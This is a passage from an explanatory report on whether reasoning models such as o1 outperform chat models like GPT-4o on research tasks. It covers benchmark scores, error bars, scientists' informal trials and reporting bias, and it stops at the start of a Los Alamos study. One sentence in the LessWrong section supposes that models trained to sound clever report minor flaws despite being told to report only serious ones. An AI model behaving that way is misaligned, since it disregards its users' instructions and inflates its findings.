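# Do reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improve on earlier language models for research tasks, and how can the claim be tested?

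## What reasoning models are and what "better for research" can mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, in September 2024. Many scientists soon reported that o1-preview helped their research more than GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship until then. Such a report can mean several things, some much easier to test than others. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the two kinds of model differ.

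### How a model comes to reason before it answers

A chat model such as GPT-4o produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes in the question, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in which developers build such a model. They first train the network to predict the next token across very large collections of web pages, books and code. They then fine-tune it on example instructions with good responses, and finally adjust it towards the kind of answer that people rank highest. This procedure doesn't set aside any text for intermediate reasoning. If the reply opens with the answer, all the computation behind that answer has to happen before the first token.

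A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, provides that room. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model writes 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, before giving the answer, 21. It predicts each line from the text so far, including the earlier steps, so no single prediction has to be hard. The model can also abandon an approach that fails, which is harder to do once it has written half the answer.

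Chat models can also write out a chain of thought, so seeing one is not enough to identify a reasoning model. Well before o1, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved accuracy on multi-step problems with no further training. o1 differs because OpenAI trained it to produce long, useful chains whether or not the user asks for them.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that launched o1-preview, describes that training only in outline and does not specify the problems or the scoring. According to OpenAI, o1 learned in training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one was failing. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model generally attempts a problem many times, and a checker scores each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running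 the code. The training algorithm then changes the network so that chains like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Training this way spares developers most of the cost of paying people to write out worked solutions. Some developers also score the individual steps, using a second network that Hao and colleagues call a process reward model.

This kind of training is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but much of research has no answer key. Whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to research problems that a program can't check is an empirical question, and exam scores are not enough to answer it.

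### Test-time compute and reasoning effort

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against both kinds of compute. Accuracy rose smoothly with each, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so steady gains required multiplying the compute each time.

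A longer chain of thought is one way to use more compute. Another is a majority vote, which means asking the same model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Anyone can also do this with a chat model.

Reasoning tokens cost money even when the user never sees them. OpenAI bills them as output, and a response usually uses from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, according to its current developer guide. In a code sample in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide to the Gemini models, solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0 takes 1,525 tokens, of which 886 are reasoning. On the day o1 launched, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described it in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a trade of cost and performance for better reasoning, and warned against treating it as simply the next step up from GPT-4o.

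Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI (2024) introduced it when it opened the full o1 to developers. OpenAI's scale now runs from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", although individual models accept only some of these. The setting can change more than the length of the chain of thought. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a model at higher effort also opens more files, verifies more of its work and gets further through a task before it checks in with the user, according to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Comparing low with high effort there therefore doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

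### From GPT-4o to models that always reason

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and o1-preview followed on 12 September. The full o1 reached ChatGPT on 5 December and developers on 17 December. OpenAI reported that the developers' version used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens per request than the preview. The scientists' reports from autumn 2024 therefore concern the preview, which OpenAI replaced within three months.

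OpenAI released o3 next, on 16 April 2025. It had trained the model to use tools while reasoning, including searching the web and running Python code (OpenAI, 2025). This made o3 more useful but harder to study. If o3 finds a paper that GPT-4o missed, the reason may be its access to a search engine rather than better reasoning.

By then other developers had begun to offer models whose reasoning users could turn up, down or off. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, let users switch reasoning on or off and set a budget for it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from April 2025, let them turn it off by setting the budget to zero tokens. Users could not turn off reasoning in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, but GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had it off by default. Such models allowed the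 on/off comparison, in which testers run the same model with reasoning on and then off. But Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text into its answer when the budget is zero.

Most of the strongest models of late 2026 again do not let users turn reasoning off. GPT-5.6, from July 2026, still accepts "none" as a reasoning setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject it. Anthropic does not let users turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, but they can on the smaller Haiku 5.5 at all but the highest effort levels. An on/off comparison now requires an older or smaller model.

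Nearly all leading models now reason. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From September 2024 to early August 2026, reasoning models set all thirteen overall records on it, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. A more recent ranking, in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, scores models on the documents and other deliverables they produce. Three of its top four entries are models running at "max" effort. The other is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which always reasons, according to the hosting company Tinfoil. In autumn 2024 scientists chose between a chat model and a reasoning model, but now they mostly choose how much reasoning to use.

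### What counts as a research task

A research task is a piece of work that a researcher does. The word "research" covers at least six kinds:

- **Literature search:** finding the papers that bear on a question and reporting their contents correctly.
- **Derivation:** getting from assumptions to a result, as in a proof or a calculation in theoretical physics.
- **Data analysis:** choosing a method, writing the code, running it and reading the output sensibly.
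- **Reproduction of studies:** rebuilding a published result from the paper, with or without the original code and data.
- **Experiment design:** deciding what to measure, with which controls, so that the outcome can tell rival explanations apart.
- **Judgement of what is worth doing:** picking the question in the first place, and dropping it when it stops paying.

A grader can check a derivation against a known result in minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and experts will disagree in the meantime. The tasks also seem to need different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's guide suggests low effort for data analysis, medium for research in general and high for long research projects. This is a vendor's advice, not a measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that one verdict will hold for all six tasks.

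A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks that a model solves with one answer per task. A *scaffold* is the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. An *agent* is a model and its scaffold, acting over many steps. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data or search results. When OpenAI tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini with web access, the models sometimes found the exact answers online, so the company blocked some websites and counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

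### Four claims that sound alike

"Reasoning models are better for research" can stand for any of these:

1. The new product beats the old one.
2. Reasoning itself causes the gain.
3. The gain survives when both models may spend the same amount.
4. Researchers get more or better work done.

Claim 1 is the easiest to test, since it only requires giving both products the same tasks. It can be true while claim 2 is false. For example, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a chat model with no separate trained reasoning phase. It scores 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 128.8 for the original GPT-4o, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. Reasoning cannot be the cause of the improvement because neither model has such a phase. GPT-4.5 also scores about the same as o1-preview (135.8), so a scientist who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 could have written the same enthusiastic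 post as one who moved to o1-preview.

Evidence for claim 2 has to come from comparing models that are alike except for reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its chat model V3. R1 scores 139.7 on the index and V3 scores 133.1. The two are a closer match than o1 and GPT-4o, although R1 had extra training as well as extra time to answer. Comparing the same model with reasoning turned on and off gives a closer match still. Epoch also reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leading laboratories were putting their best work into reasoning models for most of that period.

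Claim 3 is about money and time. A reasoning model writes far more tokens per question, so a fair test compares it with a chat model given the same budget, perhaps used for many attempts and a majority vote. OpenAI's launch data allow a rough version of this test. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single attempt. On exam mathematics, repeated attempts helped far less than trained reasoning. But OpenAI gave no token counts, so we can't tell which model used more tokens. The company later wrote that o3 outperforms o1 at equal cost and latency, which is the right form of comparison, but both of those are reasoning models.

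How much claim 3 matters depends on who is paying. It will matter a great deal to a group that sorts a million abstracts, but a theorist who would lose a week to a sign error may be willing to pay fifty times as much for an answer that is right slightly more often.

Claim 4 is about people, and better answers from a model do not guarantee it. The researcher still has to pose the question, check the replies and discard the bad ones, and a long, fluent, wrong derivation can take more time to check than a short one. Testing the claim means measuring what researchers produce with and without the model. For its launch post, OpenAI had human trainers vote between anonymised responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o, which measures only which responses people prefer. Claim 4 also does not depend on claims 2 and 3. A laboratory could get more done with o3 because of its web search, at several times the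 price, and its scientists would be correct to report that the new model helped.

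## OpenAI's launch tests of o1 against GPT-4o

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it published test scores for GPT-4o, o1-preview and the full o1, which users could not yet try. OpenAI said it ran these tests to "highlight the reasoning improvement", so they are not representative of scientific work. The test closest to research is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

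### What GPQA Diamond asks

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, had specialists write questions with four possible answers each. People who held or were studying for a PhD in a question's field then attempted it, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. On the 448 questions of the main set, the PhD group scored 65% and the outsiders 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The questions are "Google-proof" in the sense that, even with web access, the outsiders scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

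Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models, includes a sample question on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. Given the lifetimes of two quantum states, the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences is large enough to tell them apart. The uncertainty principle is easy to look up, but the test-taker still has to see that it applies and do the calculation.

*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes Diamond as the most selective part of Rein and colleagues' collection of 546 questions. According to Vals AI, a question qualified for Diamond if both expert checkers answered it correctly and at most one of three outsiders did. This rule favours questions that are hard for outsiders but have an answer experts agree on.

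### The scores

OpenAI ran o1 at its highest compute setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The question counts come from *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study that ran nine models on the same questions.

| | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, one answer (pass@1) | 198 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
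| Physics, one answer | 86 | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| Chemistry, one answer | 93 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| Biology, one answer | 19 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| All subjects, majority vote of 64 | 198 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

The relevant lead for the scientists' early reports is o1-preview's 22.7 points over GPT-4o. The full o1 led GPT-4o by 26.7 points, or about 53 more correct answers: 29 in physics, 23 in chemistry and one or two in biology.

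Balachandran and colleagues found a similar split. o1 and the four other reasoning models they tested all scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology, even though they wrote more tokens on the chemistry questions. The researchers suggest that many of the physics questions can be solved in several simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge. If that is right, the models improved most at the kind of work that reinforcement learning on checkable problems trains directly.

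In Vals AI's own runs of GPQA, o1 scored 73.2% and the original GPT-4o scored 50.3%, even though the prompts told every model to reason step by step. There is little sign that developers inflate their GPQA scores. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them, although o1 was not among the eight.

OpenAI also announced that o1 had outscored human experts. The PhDs it recruited got just under 70%, according to a *Nature* news story excerpted by Human Progress. But Balachandran and colleagues give an expert score of 81.3% on Diamond, which would put o1 behind. Neither figure is a clean yardstick: the higher one is probably flattering, because questions got into Diamond partly by being ones that experts had answered correctly. (Some leaderboards, including Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, quote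 65% as the expert score on Diamond, but that number belongs to the main set.)

### How much of the gap could be luck

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically move if the writers had produced a different 198 questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly:

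standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of GPT-4o's score is √(0.506 × 0.494/198) = 0.0355, or 3.55 points, and that of o1's score is 2.98 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.55² + 2.98²), about 4.6 points. o1's 26.7-point lead is nearly six times as large, and its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 18 to 36 points. o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o is nearly five times its standard error, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain either lead.

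The 4-point difference between o1-preview and o1 has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the interval runs from about −4.5 to +12.5. We can't tell from this test alone whether the full o1 was any better than the preview.

The table has too few biology questions to show whether o1 would help a biologist more than GPT-4o. On the 19 questions, o1 leads GPT-4o by 7.6 points, with a standard error of about 15. In OpenAI's majority-vote results for biology, o1 scores lower than o1-preview, 68.4% to 73.7%, but the difference is only one question, 13 right instead of 14.

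These standard errors are probably somewhat too large. GPT-4o's 61.6% in biology would be 11.7 of the 19 questions, which isn't a whole number, so OpenAI must have averaged over several attempts. Averaging removes some of the noise. A paired comparison would remove more, because both models answered the same questions, but OpenAI didn't publish the question-level results. Even with a paired test of this size, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 7.5 points in Miller's worked example, which has 198 questions and ten answers to each.

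The standard error also doesn't account for contamination. If o1 had seen the questions in training, its score would be too high however many questions there were. Balachandran and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing models' scores on the AIME mathematics exams of 1983 to 2024 with their scores on the February 2025 exam, which is more recent than the version of o1 they tested. o1's score dropped by 7 points, while the score of Llama 3.1 405B, a chat model from Meta, dropped from 40% to 1%. So memorised questions probably account for little of o1's lead in mathematics, and it would be a bit surprising if GPQA were very different.

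### Could GPT-4o catch up by trying more often?

The majority-vote row is a rough check on whether o1 scores higher only because it uses more compute. Taking the majority vote of 64 answers to each question raises GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, still 17 points below o1-preview's score with a single answer.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose GPT-4o picks the right option in 40% of attempts and one particular wrong option in 50%. A vote over many attempts will nearly always select the wrong option, so voting does worse than a single attempt. Adding votes makes the model's answer more consistent, but on questions like this one it also makes the answer more likely to be wrong.

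In Vals AI's runs, o1 used about 5,000 tokens per question and GPT-4o about 1,700, and o1's output tokens cost four times as much as those of the original GPT-4o. One answer from o1 therefore cost roughly ten to twenty times as much as one from GPT-4o. At those prices, 64 answers from GPT-4o cost at least three times as much as a single answer from o1, but o1's single answers still scored higher on these questions, at 73.2%.

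Balachandran and colleagues reach a more favourable view of chat models. They gave GPT-4o five attempts at each question and counted it as correct if any of the five was right. GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average of about 78%. They conclude that a chat model is very likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's, and that simpler training could have achieved the same gains. But a multiple-choice test can't support these conclusions. With four options, five random guesses include the right answer 1 − (3/4)⁵ of the time, or 76%, which is about what GPT-4o scored.

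Tests with open answers avoid this problem. In an early independent comparison, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gave GPT-4o several kinds of extra help. In "best of 8", GPT-4o writes eight answers and then picks one itself. In the "agent workflow", a scaffold splits the task into parts, with instructions written for that kind of task. GPQA was not among their tests. The figures are percentages correct:

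| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, best of 8 | GPT-4o, agent workflow | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 12.2 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 44.0 |
| USACO (programming) | 5.0 | 7.9 | 22.2 | 44.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 13.1 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Collie (writing under strict constraints) | 43.4 | 38.5 | 46.1 | 34.1 |

In mathematics and programming, no method brought GPT-4o close to o1-preview, although the scaffold closed about half the gap in programming. On HotpotQA, the models' scores were too close for 274 questions to show which was better. On Collie, where a typical task is to write three sentences without certain words, o1-preview did worse than plain GPT-4o. Having GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its own answers lowered its score on three of the four tests.

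The automatic methods scored low partly because GPT-4o is a poor judge of its own answers. When people chose from four HotpotQA answers instead, accuracy rose to 33%, about twice that of any automatic method. A researcher who reads several drafts and keeps the best may therefore get more out of a chat model than these scores suggest, if they can recognise the right one.

Eight attempts is not many, but allowing more doesn't seem to change the result. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave chat models up to 256 attempts per question on tests that included GPQA Diamond. Llama 3.3 70B still scored lower than a version of Llama 70B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. This pair is better matched than GPT-4o and o1 because the two models differ mainly in their reasoning training.

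Studies disagree on whether one long attempt generally beats many short ones. For small mathematics models with equal token budgets, *L1* (2025) reports that voting is almost always worse than a longer chain of thought. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports gains of 11 to 14.6% on GPQA Diamond when a model refines its answer in successive steps instead of voting over independent ones. But Wang and colleagues found that voting beat repeated revision. The disagreement is about how best to spend tokens on a given model, which is a separate question from whether reasoning training helps.

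### Which answers people preferred

OpenAI had its trainers compare anonymised responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks, and OpenAI concluded that the model was not suited to every use. The finding on natural-language tasks fits the Collie result, and it matters for research because scientists spend much of their day drafting and editing.

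Data analysis is also a research task, so this test is closer to a scientist's work than GPQA is. However, a trainer who can't check a statistical analysis may vote for the response that looks more thorough, and hiding the model's name doesn't prevent this. The text of OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of prompts or trainers, or the trainers' expertise, so the "large margin" is hard to interpret.

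### From an exam to research

OpenAI cautioned that the GPQA result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Those problems are unusually tidy, because each has a known answer that someone has checked is unambiguous and listed among four options. Of the kinds of research task, GPQA comes closest to derivation, but the model is scored only on the option it picks, not on its working. The test doesn't involve finding papers, handling data or deciding what to measure.

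Still, a physicist who uses a model to work through a calculation will have fewer errors to catch if it gets 89% of graduate-level physics questions right instead of 60%, and this may partly explain scientists' enthusiastic first impressions. The physics score is weak evidence about how a model would do on problems that nobody has solved yet. OpenAI later built another test, FrontierScience, that includes open-ended research tasks.

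GPQA Diamond can no longer distinguish the best models. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. Artificial Analysis now puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers, and the same model at a different effort setting at 96.1%, a difference of less than half a question. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the test "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. Other models passed o1's score long ago, some of them without reasoning. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.6% with its reasoning turned off, six points more than o1.

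## Single prompts tried by scientists

Scientists began posting trials of o1 within days of its release. They used problems from their own work, which are closer to research than multiple-choice questions are. But a typical trial had one problem, one attempt and one judge, who knew which model had written the answer.

### The best-known trials

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had early access to a prototype of o1. He first repeated a vaguely worded question that he had once put to an older GPT model. The question can be answered by recognising that it calls for Cramér's theorem, a result in probability theory about how quickly large deviations from an average become unlikely. The older model had mentioned some relevant concepts but made up the details. The prototype named the theorem and gave an answer that fully satisfied Tao.

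Tao then gave o1 a hard problem in complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, which he had earlier worked on with GPT-4. With a lot of hints, o1 reached a correct and well-written solution, but it didn't come up with the key ideas itself and made some nontrivial mistakes. Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", in a remark that Willison reposted on 15 September 2024. Tao considered earlier models closer to an actually incompetent student.

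Tao described two more trials in which he had no answer from an earlier model to compare with o1's. In one, he asked o1 to plan a proof about prime numbers in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model divided the work sensibly, but its code had several errors. In the other, it perfectly answered a question from MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's questions, though Tao pointed out that the published answer might have been in its training data.

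Tao found o1 clearly better than an older model in one trial and a partial improvement in the other. Both older answers came from models that predate GPT-4o, so neither trial directly tests whether o1 was better than GPT-4o. Tao thought one or two further rounds of improvement might produce a tool of significant use in research. OpenAI's article *Terence Tao* (March 2026) describes him as a regular ChatGPT user who makes images and code for his papers with it.

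Mario Krenn, a quantum physicist, compared answers to questions in his own field and preferred o1's. OpenAI presented his experience in *Mario Krenn* (2024) on the day o1-preview launched. OpenAI chose which scientists to feature in its launch material, so it was unlikely to include a disappointed one. For comparison, Rithvik's *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (2026) tested 15 models on 20 tasks, assessing each model three times on each task, for a total of 900 assessments.

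Kyle Kabasares, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, had o1 rebuild code from his physics PhD, in which he measured the masses of supermassive black holes. The rebuild took about an hour and six prompts, according to Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology site that summarised his comments to reporters. Writing the original had taken him about ten months, but he had spent those months working out what the program should do, and by 2024 he could describe it. He considered the new code only a starting point. He had asked o1 to generate synthetic data for it to run on, and real telescope data would have needed further processing in other software.

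Nobody gave GPT-4o the same six prompts, so the trial can't show whether o1 was better at this than GPT-4o. The trial does suggest that a model can save a researcher a lot of typing. *ReplicationBench* (2025) later turned the idea into a benchmark in which agents try to replicate astrophysics papers.

### Trials with a better comparison

Some less famous trials had better controls. In *o1-preview is pretty good at doing ML on an unknown dataset*, a blogger gave o1-preview a task that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced had already attempted. Each example in the data has 512 points in a plane, some of which form a shape, and the model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape. The earlier models' programs did no better than chance. o1-preview's program reached 56% accuracy on the second submission, crashed on the third and reached 77% on the fourth. With longer training,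 the fourth version reached 91%.

This trial has two advantages over Tao's. GPT-4o is one of the models compared, and the score comes from held-out test data instead of someone's opinion. But the trial covers only one task and one conversation, and the result depends on which submission counts, because the fifth and last submission scored only 41%.

In *ChatGPT o1-preview can code Stan*, Bob Carpenter asked o1-preview to derive the physics of Galileo's experiment with a ball on a slope. He then asked it to estimate gravity from the ball's travel times by writing a program in Stan, a programming language for statistical models. Carpenter had already written his own program, and o1-preview's was close to it. He also found its algebra much better than that of earlier versions of ChatGPT, but he was comparing it with his general experience of them, not with their answers to this question.

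Carpenter could judge the Stan code as an expert, but he had forgotten the physics and had to check it against online tutorials. The formula is right for a solid ball that rolls without slipping, which takes √(14s²/5gh) to reach the bottom of a slope of length s and height h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Carpenter made a small error just outside his own field when he described this as the case with no friction. Without friction, the ball would slide instead of rolling and arrive about 15% sooner.

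### The LessWrong dispute

In March 2025 Dean Valentine published a much gloomier account. Valentine's company, ZeroPath, uses language models to look for security flaws in large programs. Its results had improved a lot in 2024, when it replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model. Two later versions of Sonnet had brought small gains, but no other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, had made a significant difference on the company's internal tests or helped its developers find more bugs. Other AI start-up founders had told Valentine much the same. The post first appeared on ZeroPath's blog and then spread widely on the forum LessWrong, according to Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*.

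Valentine considered three explanations. Developers might be cheating on benchmarks, or the benchmarks might not measure usefulness. Or the models might be capable enough but trained to sound clever in conversation, so that they reported possible flaws even when ZeroPath had told them to report only serious ones.

Discussing cheating, one commenter pointed to a test whose questions the search company Kagi keeps private. GPT-4.5 scored 69% and GPT-4o 48%, a gain that would be hard to get by memorising answers. But both are chat models, so the gain is not evidence about reasoning models.

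A member of OpenAI's evaluation staff preferred the word "narrow" to Valentine's description of the progress. This person saw overwhelming evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly defined coding problems, but weaker evidence for broad, fuzzy tasks. Other commenters blamed the set-up. One argued that o1 was a poor agent without a scaffold designed for it. Another security developer had seen the same pattern as Valentine, but had not yet seriously adapted the prompts to OpenAI's reasoning models. ZeroPath's results may therefore partly reflect how well each new model fitted a system built around an older one.

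Another developer in the thread informally compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and reported that the model did better than its predecessor but that turning reasoning on brought no further gain. Reading the chain of thought was still useful because it showed the developers where the model had misunderstood a prompt.

Valentine's evidence is better than a single prompt, since the company ran each new model on the same kind of work. But without the number of tasks or the scores, outsiders can't tell how large an improvement the tests would have detected. Valentine and Tao could both have been right, because Tao was asking well-posed mathematical questions, while ZeroPath's models had to find their way around a large program and decide what mattered. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, a reader asked in the thread whether the experience had changed. The reply was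 "Completely different", with praise for the vulnerabilities that the newest models were finding.

### How little one result proves

Unlike most ordinary software, an AI tool can give different outputs for the same input. Tao has compared its output to a random draw from a range of outputs that cluster around the right one but are often subtly wrong. If he had asked o1 the Cramér question ten times, the theorem might have been named in all ten answers or only two.

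One answer is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. A model with a 5% success rate will still succeed on its first attempt one time in twenty, so one success on one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%.

A comparison between two models has two random results instead of one. Suppose the old and new models each solve a certain task 40% of the time. The new one will succeed where the old one fails in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of trials, even though they are equally good. If the new model's true rate is 70% and the old one's is 30%, this happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of trials. The full set of outcomes is:

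| Result of one trial | Both models at 40% | New model at 70%, old at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new model succeeds | 24% | 49% |
| Only the old model succeeds | 24% | 9% |
| Both succeed | 16% | 21% |
| Both fail | 36% | 21% |

A win for the new model is about twice as likely if it is better than if it isn't, so one win should about double the odds that it is better. Someone who started at 50% should now be about 67% confident. This is some evidence, but much less than the excitement over a solved problem would suggest.

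The sign test is a simple way to compare two models on several tasks. It ignores ties and calculates how likely a split between wins and losses at least this uneven would be if each were a coin flip. Five wins and no losses give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six wins and no losses give 0.031, so at least six tasks that aren't ties are needed to reach the threshold. A full test needs more, because even if the new model's true success rate is 70% and the old model's is 30%, the new model will win all of the first six tasks that aren't ties only 36% of the time.

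### Which results people hear about

The odds double only if the scientist would have reported any outcome. Suppose ten scientists each try one task, and the public learns only that at least one of them saw the new model win. If the models are equally good, this will happen 1 − 0.76¹⁰ = 94% of the time. If the new one is better, as in the table's last column, it will happen 99.9% of the time. The news then multiplies the odds by only 1.07, so it provides almost no evidence that the new model is better.

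Tao has himself pointed out that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to report it, and that their posts are less likely to go viral if they do. The effect can be large. In early 2026, when AI solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős were making news, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a new database of attempts put the actual success rate at one to two percent. Many of the successes were also less dramatic than they sounded. Scientific American found that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, but mostly by searching the literature.

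Sharing a success with o1 could also benefit the person who shared it. Kabasares has called his videos "silly little experiments with AI", but two of them brought his YouTube channel a much larger audience. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *O1 Spotlight*, invited people to post their favourite experiences with the model. One contributor had given up on an Excel version of an invoicing task after GPT-4o struggled with it, and never tried that version on o1-preview, which did not accept uploaded files at the time. A reader could easily mistake such a post for a comparison of the two models on the same task.

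Even a scientist who reports everything has usually picked the prompt and knows which model is new. In March 2025 Willison quoted the blogger Thane Ruthenis, who thought that a developer could easily pass such informal checks by giving a model a better personality. Ruthenis was at first impressed by the summaries from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, but later decided that most of them were poor in substance. Hiding the models' names removes part of this problem. For Google Research's *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, experts wrote 67 questions and scored the answers of six systems, including GPT-4o, without knowing which system had written each answer. They marked qualities such as balance and comprehensiveness separately, which makes it harder for a pleasant style to raise the whole score.

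Contamination is harder for a single user to rule out. Kabasares's dissertation is free online, so o1 could have learned the method from it. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha tried to check for this when he tested o3 on the code from a book about web browsers. He asked the model how the code in one chapter was organised and what a particular function did, and its answers looked like intelligent guesses. The check is sensible, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recall it on request.

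### What a single prompt can show

A single success shows that something is possible, particularly when anyone can check the output. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 281 is correct regardless of how many other attempts failed, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open mathematical problem. But one proof doesn't show that a mathematician can rely on the model for the next problem. The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which Willison quoted in December 2024, calls this the capability-reliability gap and gives the example of a food-delivery app that works only 80% of the time.

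A single failure can also refute a universal claim, such as the claim that GPT-5 gets every easy question right. *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025) describes asking GPT-5 an old question about rotating a tic-tac-toe board. GPT-5 failed, doing no better than a model had a few months before. But a commenter objected that there are many GPT-5 models, and the result can't count against a particular one unless the tester records which model answered.

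Tao's trials are perhaps most useful as a source of hypotheses. o1 did well when it had to recognise a known theorem but badly when it had to supply the key idea. This suggests that reasoning models improved more at applying known mathematics than at having new ideas. Someone could test this with a set of problems of each kind.

Tao's Cramér trial is also a good example of how to run such a check, because he reused a stored prompt. He had chosen the question before he saw o1, so he couldn't have picked it to suit the new model, and he didn't have to rely on his memory of the old answer. A scientist who writes a fresh prompt can keep rewording it until the new model succeeds, without giving the old model the same help.

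Stored prompts are biased because people tend to keep the ones that went wrong. If a model solves a task 40% of the time but happened to fail when the scientist saved the prompt, a new model that is no better would still have a 40% chance of solving it, and its success would look like progress. Scientists can correct for this by rerunning the old model alongside the new one, several times each. Keeping the answer private also helps. Tao had previously mentioned the Cramér question online, but had not fully given away the answer.

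## Sixteen research problems at Los Alamos and Michigan

Researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, were at a meeting at the University of Michigan when OpenAI released o1-preview. The group soon began discussing the model and decided to try it on their own research. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

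Almost twenty researchers took part, most of them mid-career. The day after o1-preview's release, the organisers asked each of them to choose a meaningful technical problem in science, mathematics or security and work on it with the model. They had five and a half days, and most spent three working days. The 16 projects ranged from nuclear safety calculations to protein design. Unlike scientists who post a striking answer online, these researchers had agreed to report back before they knew how the model would do, so the study includes several failures.

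### What the ratings measured

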